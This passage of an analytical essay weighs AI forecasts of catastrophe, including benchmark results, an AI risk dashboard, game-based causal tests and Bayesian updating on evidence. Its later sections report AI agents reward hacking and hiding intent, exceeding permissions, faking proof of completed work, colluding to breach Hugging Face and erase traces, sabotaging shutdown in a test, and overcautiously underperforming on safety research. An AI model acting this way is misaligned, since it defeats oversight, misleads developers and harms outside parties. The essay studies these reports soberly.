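Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the market price they were given. A stricter test compared entries with the price on the day forecasts were due, which is newer and more accurate. In that test, 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Some of the 442 may still have improved slightly on the price they were given. Cassi and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, do beat the market if each is tested alone.

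Dependence on market prices matters for forecasts of AI risk because nobody can supply a trustworthy price for a catastrophe that might kill the winning bettors before they are paid. In ForecastBench's own runs, which lack the tools that outside entrants may use, forecasts made without a market price were close to guessing. How much systems with those tools depend on prices is unknown, because their makers don't have to publish what information the systems were given.

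### Results on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a contest each season, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer about fifty questions on the news. Alexander reports that people took the top two places in the spring of 2026 and Preseen's system came third. Partway through the summer contest, Preseen's system had dropped to about fortieth. Two people and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. With so few questions, rankings depend heavily on luck. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that an AI would win the summer Cup and a 95% chance that one would win before 2030.

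Metaculus also compares AI models with its professional forecasters over many questions. Alexander estimated that in July 2026 the best AI systems would score about 31 to the professionals' 36. This is itself a forecast, which he made by extending the trend for ordinary models and adding nine months of progress for a good scaffold. In his later article on the forecasting agenda, he cited the Cup among the evidence that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters. It is safer to say that AI is close to the best people on short-run questions about the news.

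In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that one founder told him their company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a betting exchange. Part of that gain would come from speed, because a program can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week. Outsiders also hear mainly from the founders whose systems won. Harford recalls Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who prospered by advertising his successes.

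### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard of AI models' forecasts of catastrophic risks. It uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one number, with at most one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their four forecasts.

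AIRO defines a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and an AI catastrophe as one whose proximate cause is AI.

| Median forecast, 10 September 2026 | Caused by AI | From any cause | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By the end of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

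The figure for 2050 is three times the human expert panel's. The figures imply that, after the first year, the risk from AI averages about 0.14% a year until the end of 2030, about 0.29% a year from then until 2050, and about 0.14% a year for the rest of the century. This makes 2030 to 2050 the most dangerous period in the models' forecasts, although medians for separate dates may come from different models.

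For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the four forecasts were therefore between 4.5% and 7.5%, well above Opus 5's.

With only four models, replacing one can change the median a lot. Suppose the forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, which fits the published figures. If a model with a forecast of 2% replaced the one at 7.5%, the median would fall from 6% to 3.5% even if nothing in the world had changed. Harford, writing in October, gave the dashboard's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. The fall in the dashboard's figure could reflect news, a change of models or random variation in their answers. The rule of one model per family also doesn't guarantee much variety, since OpenAI made two of the original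 four and Anthropic made the others.

AIRO also examines how the risk depends on the speed of AI progress. The models' median forecast for the highest score on the Epoch index by 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed that the score would reach the model's own 75th percentile, which it gave a 25% chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, each model's forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose. The increase for the group was a factor of 1.42, enough to raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

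This rise is modest compared with the human panel's. The panel's estimate for 2030 was about 12 times higher in a rapid scenario than in a slow one, but those scenarios were very different, while AIRO's question was about a somewhat better score six months ahead. The factor is also a conditional forecast. A high score in March might indicate that companies are racing and cutting corners, in which case holding the score down would not reduce the risk by the same factor.

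### What the record supports

The institute's practical reasons for using AI forecasters are that they can answer hundreds of questions without tiring and update their answers as news arrives. It trusts their forecasts mainly because AI forecasting has improved along with AI's other abilities and reached parity on ForecastBench. It claims only that this gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may now be the best available.

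Cassi's system ranked first there, but AIRO doesn't use it. Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind specialised ones, so AIRO's four may be nearly as good. The number of questions is a bigger limitation. Distinguishing a forecaster who correctly says 0.1% from one who says 0.01% takes around 13,000 resolved questions (see the section on track records), and AI entrants on ForecastBench have had at most 3,076 market questions resolve. ForecastBench's results therefore can't show whether 0.01% is the right figure for the next 12 months or ten times too low.

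AIRO also forecasts smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems acting against their users' wishes. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Harford points out that people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. How much they can learn depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. Suppose an AI accident that kills 1,000 people happens once in five years on average. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an accident a third as frequent, one that kills 800 million has a chance of about 0.03% a year. If it makes an accident half as frequent, the chance is 0.33%. A good record of forecasting small harms would help in estimating how often they happen, but estimating the chance of a catastrophe from that would still require an argument about causes.

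Standard scores may also hide a weakness in the best models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested up to 30 models on series that grow at an accelerating rate and may then collapse, such as case counts in an epidemic. Each model forecast a central value and a range of possible values. On weekly measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, more capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead (the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). When growth was linear, the more capable models kept their advantage even if the series later crashed.

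The better models detected the growth and raised the top of their range to follow it. A yes-or-no question can miss this error completely. If cases fall from 1,000 to 900, two models that both gave a 40% chance of more than 1,000 get the same Brier score. But if one put its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at 500,000, a hospital that planned for 500,000 would waste a great deal of money. Telling the models what the numbers measured removed the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation.

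AI progress is itself a fast-growing series whose growth may or may not continue. So far, AI forecasters have underestimated it, as people have, although the study might lead one to expect the opposite. It is therefore hard to say whether AIRO's figures for 2050 are likely to be too high or too low.

### Replaying a game with one change

About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, people in the field think AI is still behind top superforecasters and expect gradual improvement. They hope to have a better measure within months.

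Forecasts on causal questions, about what would happen if someone changed something, are harder to score because we can't observe what would have happened otherwise. One possible method is to forecast outcomes under many combinations of circumstances. In the earlier example of a regulator who inspects mostly reckless companies, an AI could forecast accident rates for reckless and careful companies separately, then compare inspected and uninspected companies of the same kind. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which a program could handle even though a person couldn't. The method still fails if nobody thinks to include recklessness. Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

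Researchers have tested AI forecasts using Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, trade and fight. They can load a saved game, change one thing and play on, so they know the outcome both with and without the change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave AI models a written report of a game at turn 60 and asked about turns 90 to 270. On yes-or-no questions, nine models had average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313, whereas answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The models made almost no mistakes about turn 60 itself, so they had read the reports correctly.

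The researchers then changed one civilisation's government to a republic, or gave it 500 gold. On average, all nine models forecast the altered game better when they knew of the change than when they didn't. In a separate test, Opus 4.5's Brier score worsened from 0.169 in the original game to 0.360 with the change of government. With a dummy condition it was 0.165, so the wording alone didn't cause the decline. These results are compatible, because knowing about a change can improve a model's forecasts even when the altered game is much harder to predict. Lee and colleagues describe the tests as demonstrations, too small to establish much.

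Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger experiment with 475 games and 11 models, including Opus 5, one of AIRO's four. They replayed each saved game with no change, with a real change such as extra money or more hostile neighbours, and with a placebo, a change that should make little or no difference. They scored the predicted effects as

1 − (sum of errors ÷ sum of true effects),

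ignoring signs in both sums. Predicting every effect exactly scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change really adds two cities and a model predicts five, the error is three and the score is 1 − 3 ÷ 2 = −0.5.

Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance. When predicting the size of effects, nine of the 11 scored below −0.3 in the standard games, so they would have done better by predicting no change. The models changed their forecasts as much for placebos as for real changes. Randomness in the game didn't cause the low scores, since Li and colleagues estimate that a perfect forecaster would score 0.39, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.13 with tools and a manual on the game.

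Models that were good at ordinary forecasts were not reliably good at causal ones. A regulator who asked such a system whether inspections reduce accidents might well get the right answer, but should be wary of any estimate of the size of the effect. The game Freeciv is much simpler than an economy, and its players follow fixed rules, so real effects are probably harder to predict than effects in the game. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting might still be similar in the game and in a real economy.

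### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

AI forecasters usually explain their numbers. A reader may accept a 7% forecast for colds because the four reasons given for it sound sensible, but the system could have produced the number in some other way and added the reasons afterwards, as people also do.

Two 2025 studies from Anthropic show that a language model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong or incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and selected the cases where a hint had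 changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

A market price is a hint of this kind. One leading ForecastBench entry had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the market price. Any written reasons it gave might have discussed only politics, without mentioning the price. Dominus cautions that a close match doesn't prove copying, because a good forecaster and a good market will often agree. An experimenter could test for copying by changing the price in the prompt and checking whether the forecast moves and whether the explanation mentions the price.

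Sometimes a model states a good reason and then doesn't use it in its forecast. Merrill and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 figures from Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s. The model wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but decided to follow the trend anyway and gave central forecasts about seven million times too high. When asked directly about such episodes, models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases. Li and colleagues found a related problem when they checked models' intermediate predictions against the game's records and found errors that didn't show in the final scores.

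None of these studies tested explanations for forecasts of AI catastrophe. Readers can judge an AI's explanation as they would any other argument, but until someone runs such a test, they shouldn't assume that a convincing explanation makes the forecast more reliable.

### Asking AI systems how dangerous AI is

AI models learn from what people have written, including thousands of pages about AI risk and published estimates of it. A model's estimate of 6% may partly repeat a blend of those estimates. Four models trained on much the same text will share its mistakes, and taking their median will not remove them. Developers also train models in how to discuss AI, and might want them to sound reassuring or appropriately concerned.

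A dangerous system might also have a reason to understate the danger. Its record on ordinary questions would not expose this, since it could forecast elections honestly and distort only its answers about AI. In an invented example, an honest system gives a low estimate 90% of the time if the true risk is low and 20% of the time if it is high. A low estimate then favours low risk by 4.5 to 1. Now suppose that if the risk is high, there is a 50% chance that the system hides it by always giving a low estimate. The chance of a low estimate when the risk is high rises to 60% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), and a low estimate favours low risk by only 1.5 to 1. A high estimate is weakened less. It favours high risk by 8 to 1 if every system is honest and by 4 to 1 if some hide the danger.

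Nothing published suggests that AIRO's models are hiding anything, and their estimates are higher than the human experts', which concealment would not usually cause. Adding models from more companies would reduce the influence of any one company, but would do less to reduce errors from the text all the models learn from. Researchers could also ask the models to predict how AI systems, including themselves, will behave in a particular safety test, and then run the test. Those forecasts could be checked within hours, and they are much more relevant to AI risk than forecasts of share prices.

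## The behaviour of AI systems as a test of the arguments

If the argument from goals is right about AI systems far more capable than people, it should also be right about some things that existing systems do. Omohundro, Bostrom and Yudkowsky worked out much of it before anyone had built a capable general-purpose system, so they can't have fitted it to how such systems behave. The table lists four implications of their reasoning and Wiener's. For each implication, it gives an early publication that stated it and what someone who rejects the reasoning might expect instead.

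| Implication | Early statement | What a rival view expects |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems exploit flaws in the objectives people give them | Wiener, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, 1960 | Systems that understand instructions better exploit fewer flaws |
| They seek resources or continued operation as a means to other goals | Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives*, 2008 | They keep to the kind of task they learned in training |
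| They deceive their overseers when that pays | Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Developers can train systems to be honest, so deception is rare |
| Human values are hard to convey to them | Yudkowsky, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, 2007 | They learn what people want from ordinary language and examples |

None of these works gave a probability or a date for the implication, so readers have to judge how strongly each side should have expected what later happened.

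### Cheating on tests

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding high scores, which a system might earn by writing code that passes a set of checks. A system is **reward hacking** when it gets a high score without doing what the developers wanted, perhaps by altering the checks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that its models got better at this as they became more capable. When OpenAI penalised models for writing down plans to cheat, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intentions.

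Cheating was still common in 2026. METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which all five models cheated on cyber tasks and most didn't admit it when asked.

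These results fit Wiener's warning well, and they count against the idea that better understanding would be enough to stop cheating. But the rate of cheating varies greatly between models. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) published a comparison in which the lowest rates of reward hacking, between 0.7% and 9.5%, all belonged to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates from the same comparison of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If greater capability always led to more cheating, GPT-6.2 Astra should have had one of the highest rates.

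Developers may be able to train most of this behaviour away, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, or the best models may recognise the tests. The comparison used 25 scenarios. In a report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra that the model could tell when it was being tested. OpenAI also found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely to leave known obstacles out of its accounts of its work.

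### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* adds that much of the activity on the board concerned tasks that were impossible as set, which agents could pass only by tricking the scorer.

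The agents apparently knew they were breaking the rules. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) quotes the investigators' finding that agents "realized this activity was out of scope and unethical" but joined because they thought the cheating research would be broadly useful. Some tried to edit their own records to remove signs that they had seen an answer.

The attack matches three of the four implications. The agents exploited a flawed objective, gained access to other computers to do so, and tried to conceal it. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to tempt agents into attacking another company, so the result is more convincing than if the test had been designed to produce it.

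The argument fits less well with the fact that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that the others could learn something. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to do that. Supporters of the argument could reply that copies of one model share a goal, while supporters of rival arguments could say that the agents had picked up habits of teamwork from human writing. Either explanation would be more persuasive if someone had offered it before July.

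The findings are also open to some doubt. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators and the author of the Bio Anchors report, told Axios that the investigators don't believe this agent deceived them but can't confirm it.

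### Seeking power for a task

Several researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will seek power. Most of the proofs build on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which, roughly speaking, counts the outcomes that each action leaves open. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four outcomes, there is a 75% chance that it does better by staying on. If staying on left 99 outcomes open instead of three, the chance would be 99%.

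*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that such theorems have struggled to show that an agent would pursue its goals to the point of catastrophe. The example illustrates this difficulty because preferring to stay on is much less extreme than disempowering humanity. The 75% figure also depends on the assumption that training picks the agent's goal at random, which Barnett and colleagues deny.

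There is less evidence for this implication than for cheating. *A testable framework for AI alignment* mentions an AI system that tried to sabotage its own shutdown even after researchers told it to allow the shutdown.

Still, that was a staged test, and METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations. It says that, outside artificial scenarios, it knows of no agent that has taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The Hugging Face agents did seek access and information as a means to an end, as Omohundro's reasoning implies, but that end was a score on the current test. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise describes the agents as seeking more capabilities to achieve their goal, because they seemed certain that nothing else mattered to whoever graded them.

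METR might not have heard about every case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that each company could leave the exercise silently and could withhold or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, and it had deeper access than earlier outside evaluators, so its failure to find long-term power-seeking is some evidence that there was none.

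### Deception with and without a plan

*AI Deception* (2025) describes the kind of deception that worries people most, in which a system hides an unintended goal until its trainers can no longer oversee it. Most observed deception is on a smaller scale. One agent in METR's collection accidentally saw the right answer, then widened its stated margin of error so that its result wouldn't look suspiciously exact. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model didn't always stay within its instructions. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the model also failed to tell people about some things it had or hadn't done.

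In November 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that at first looked like the larger kind. When its researchers used GPT-6 Astra for AI safety research, the model sometimes abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. thezvi points out in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that AI 2027 and many other accounts of AI going wrong had included systems that sabotage safety research, though the idea had also seemed rather paranoid.

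OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the two tasks in each pair had the same technical content. Researchers changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items in the safety versions and 16% in the others.

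The gap hardly changed when the researchers removed every run in which Astra openly refused. It fell to 0.75 percentage points when they also removed every run whose written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. It grew by half when they told the model to be careful. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, and thinks the simplest explanation is that Astra was overcautious about work that often involves misbehaving AI. One of the automated graders used in training had rated quietly doing less above refusing or doing the whole job, though OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the gap.

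The warning about sabotage therefore correctly predicted the behaviour, but probably not the reason for it. The behaviour could still do harm, because if a model doesn't try, researchers could wrongly conclude that a safety method fails. OpenAI also can't rule out a motive that Astra never wrote down. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, on tasks with reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed instructions to alter its written reasoning 60.9% of the time, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. As models get better at this, people will be able to learn less about their motives from their written reasoning.

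### Understanding a value and acting on it

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky imagines a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building and who wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish comes true when she is thrown out of the building. The person also wanted her alive and unhurt, but the wish didn't include that. A complete list of what people value would be very long. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares used a scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He thought this was fairly realistic for fiction about AI.

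A language model asked how to get a woman out of a burning building won't now suggest throwing her from a window. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued from this that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) should think AI somewhat easier to align than they had before. He accepted that they had always expected an advanced AI to understand human values. But he read them as also expecting that people would struggle to *specify* those values, that is, to build anything they could consult to learn how good an outcome is. GPT-4 judged outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person, and it usually did what users meant rather than what they literally said.

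The people he criticised replied that the hard part was always making a system care about human values. A system could understand those values without caring about them, just as a burglar understands that householders want to keep their jewellery. On this view, GPT-4's good answers about ethics are evidence of what it knows, but very weak evidence of what a more capable system would do.

Barnett's own quotations support both readings. MIRI's 2017 research agenda says that it isn't enough for a system to work out the intended goal. People know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. The distinction between understanding a goal and acting on it is therefore older than GPT-4, so nobody invented it to rescue the theory. But the same agenda calls it implausible, if not impossible, to write out what operators intend even for simple tasks, and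 users of language models now convey their intentions in a sentence or two. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues admitted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

Barnett seems right that conveying an intention to an AI system has proved much easier than the early examples suggested. The claim that it is hard to make a system act on that intention still stands, and events in 2026 give it some support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could describe what they were doing as unethical. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which involved no real targets, GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the limits of the task.

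But the behaviour became much less common when the researchers added that anything not listed was out of scope. A system indifferent to people's wishes wouldn't have responded much to a clearer statement of them. OpenAI also reported that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Current systems seem to act on people's intentions most of the time, but less reliably when a task is hard and the limits are vague.

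### How far to change a belief

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance to the argument's account of AI systems, which is that training leaves them with unintended goals that they pursue against people's wishes. The reader then learns that some systems cheat. If that observation had a 90% chance on the argument's account and a 60% chance on the rival account, the reader's new belief should be

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%.

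The chance on the rival account matters as much as the chance on the argument's account.

| Chance if the argument is right | Chance if the rival is right | Belief after seeing it | Belief after looking and not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 21% | 14% |
| 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

Reward hacking probably belongs near the top of the table. OpenAI's 2025 article points out that people exploit loopholes too, for instance by lying about a birthday to get free cake. Someone who thinks AI systems have broadly human motives should therefore also have expected cheating. The cheating is harder to explain for someone who confidently predicted that training would make systems do what developers want.

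Several observations are stronger evidence than one, but not by as much as it appears. Four independent observations like the one in the middle row would raise the reader's belief from 20% to 56%. But cheating, overreach and concealment often occur together, in the same systems and even in the same incident. Suppose that, given what the reader had already seen, each of the last three observations had a 95% chance if the argument's account were right and a 90% chance if the rival account were right. All four together would then raise the belief only to 31%.

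A single alarming result from a staged test is also weaker evidence when researchers have tried many set-ups. If they try 50, and each has a 5% chance of producing something alarming for reasons unconnected with the argument, the chance of at least one alarming result is 92%. A report that "an AI resisted shutdown in a test" is then almost certain whether or not the argument is right. It would be more informative to know the proportion of tests in which this happened and how strongly the instructions pushed the system towards it.

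Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies on whether they measured what they claimed to measure, covered all of it, and applied outside the laboratory. They rated the evidence for reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability. No study did well at showing that its results would hold in real use. They gave these weak ratings even though they had chosen studies partly for their influence on debate, which probably favoured striking results.

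Uuk and colleagues also argue that their ratings don't refute the theory, because the ratings cover only systems available up to mid-2025 and a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour might be irresponsible to run. These are fair points, but if evidence this weak can't count against the theory, equally weak evidence can't add much support for it.

The same goes for vague predictions, such as that AI will appear to behave well until it suddenly misbehaves. Someone who gives a 90% chance to a system cheating in a test has to give a 10% chance to it not cheating. If they later explain good behaviour as just what a cunning system would do, they have to lower the 90%. Rivals who expected obedient systems and now describe cheating as a normal human failing make the same mistake.

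An observation that the two sides consider unequally likely would be much more informative than another case of cheating. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. Suppose the argument's supporters gave a 30% chance that it would find an agent that had seized resources for use beyond its current task, outside any staged scenario, and their rivals gave 3%. Such a finding would raise the reader's probability that the argument is right from 20% to 71%, while its absence would lower that probability only to 15%.

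### From a mechanism to a catastrophe

These calculations concern the mechanism. Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires estimating how likely the mechanism is to cause one. If the chance of catastrophe is 30% when the argument's account of AI systems is right and 1% when it is wrong, raising belief in the account from 20% to 27% raises the overall risk from 6.8% to about 9%, and complete certainty in the account would raise it only to 30%.

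To go above 30%, the reader needs evidence about the later steps, such as whether misbehaving systems could defeat the people trying to stop them. METR found that in early 2026 agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. After the July attack, Cotra similarly told Axios that relying on secure test environments is a "losing battle" if more capable agents keep the same motives.

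An agent that cheats to pass a test has no obvious use for power once the test is over, and better capabilities would not by themselves give it the motive for seeking power that the argument describes. But developers are now training agents on longer tasks, and an agent with a project lasting months would have more reason to protect its access to computers and to stop people interrupting it. Nobody has yet shown whether agents trained in this way acquire aims that outlast the project.

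## Using forecasts and explanations to decide

Governments and AI companies have to choose safety measures without knowing whether agents will acquire such aims. Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe without a particular measure, *L* the loss if it happens, and *r* the share of the expected loss *pL* that the measure would remove. If the measure costs *C*, it pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

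Suppose the loss is 1,000 units and the measure costs 5.

| Who is deciding | *p* | *r* | Expected benefit | Worth 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sceptical about the risk | 0.12% | 0.5 | 0.6 | No |
| Someone worried about the risk | 20% | 0.5 | 100 | Yes |
| Someone between them who trusts the measure | 2% | 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Someone between them who doubts the measure | 2% | 0.1 | 2 | No |

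The first two probabilities are the final medians of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration. If both groups think the measure would halve the risk, it is worth taking only when *p* is above 1%, so their choice depends on whose forecast is right. The last two people agree that the risk is 2%, so for them the measure is worth taking only if *r* is above 25%.

Forecasters usually estimate *p*. But *r* is a causal claim, so estimating it requires explaining what the measure would stop companies or AI systems from doing.

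When the loss is very large, *r* matters even more, because the cost hardly matters and the decision depends mainly on whether the measure lowers the risk or raises it. If *L* were 100,000, the measure would be worth its cost even at the sceptic's 0.12%, and anyone who counts all future generations in the loss can justify almost any cost. But a measure can also raise the risk, for instance by moving AI development to less careful companies. If it raised the risk by a tenth, *r* would be −0.1, and a larger *L* would make the measure worse.

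### The case against probabilities of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't use any published estimate of extinction risk as *p*. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they said the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

Their argument begins with the premise that a government must give reasons when it limits people's freedom, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race, which everyone else can ignore. In a liberal democracy, these reasons shouldn't depend on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stopped companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, the people who lost out could fairly ask where the probability used to justify the ban came from.

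A forecaster might answer by pointing to similar cases, as car insurers do. For insurers, choosing different drivers for comparison might change the estimate by 20%. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparisons people use for AI, such as extinct animals or the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or control it.

A forecaster could also use a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

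That leaves the forecaster's track record. Few people would believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if that person was good at calling elections. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it would take far too many resolved questions to show that a forecaster overstates very small risks, which is the sample-size problem from the section on track records.

These are good reasons to distrust any exact figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they claim that the published figures are probably too high. They argue that people who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting, but they leave out reasons why estimates might be too low. They defend the omission by saying that people who want restrictive rules have the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable for deciding which rules are legitimate, but it has no bearing on how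 large the risk is. They also advise anyone who uses the numbers to prefer superforecasters to AI experts, but the experts have since proved more accurate on the 2022 tournament's AI questions.

### Declining to estimate

People who work on forecasting reply that Narayanan and Kapoor also make probability claims, but in words rather than numbers. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader could ask how small "negligible" is and how much the risk would rise.

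They also argue that probabilities are useful for events without good precedents. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine, and on 9 February Al Jazeera was still publishing an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion a 34% chance in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a single question, picked because the forecasts did well, and troops were visibly gathering at the border. It supports using probabilities to warn of events a few weeks away, but gives little reason to trust or distrust estimates for 2100.

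A stronger objection is that nobody can avoid the estimate. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* makes the general point that every policy proposal is a prediction. A government that thinks the measure in the table would halve the risk, and still rejects it, is acting as if *p* were below 1%, even if nobody wrote a number down. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the default should be to leave people free. That is a good argument against rules that restrict people, but a weak one against paying for research or testing, which restricts nobody.

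The duty to explain decisions to the public can even be a reason to publish probabilities. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes a survey on H5N1 bird flu in which most public health experts put the chance of the virus starting to spread efficiently between people at around 10%. They expected about 15% of infected people to die, so a 10% chance was serious enough to cause concern. News coverage never gave the figure, although people needed it to judge whether officials were overreacting. However, the experts had a known virus to study, and people estimating AI risk have nothing similar.

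One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also pointed out that the *p* in the rule is the risk without the measure, while an ordinary forecast already allows for what governments will probably do. Suppose the risk is 10% without a measure and 5% with it, and the government has an 80% chance of adopting it. A good forecaster will put the overall risk at 6%. An official who halves that figure will conclude that the measure removes three percentage points of risk, when it would remove five. The reader doubted that anyone could define a risk "without safety work" for AI, since companies make their products controllable in any case. But to judge a single measure, an official needs only the risk with and without that measure, assuming that other safety work continues.

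### What officials do with probabilities

Some intelligence agencies avoid using numbers to express likelihood. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages this way. A common worry is that a number makes a guess look scientific, so officials act on it too readily.

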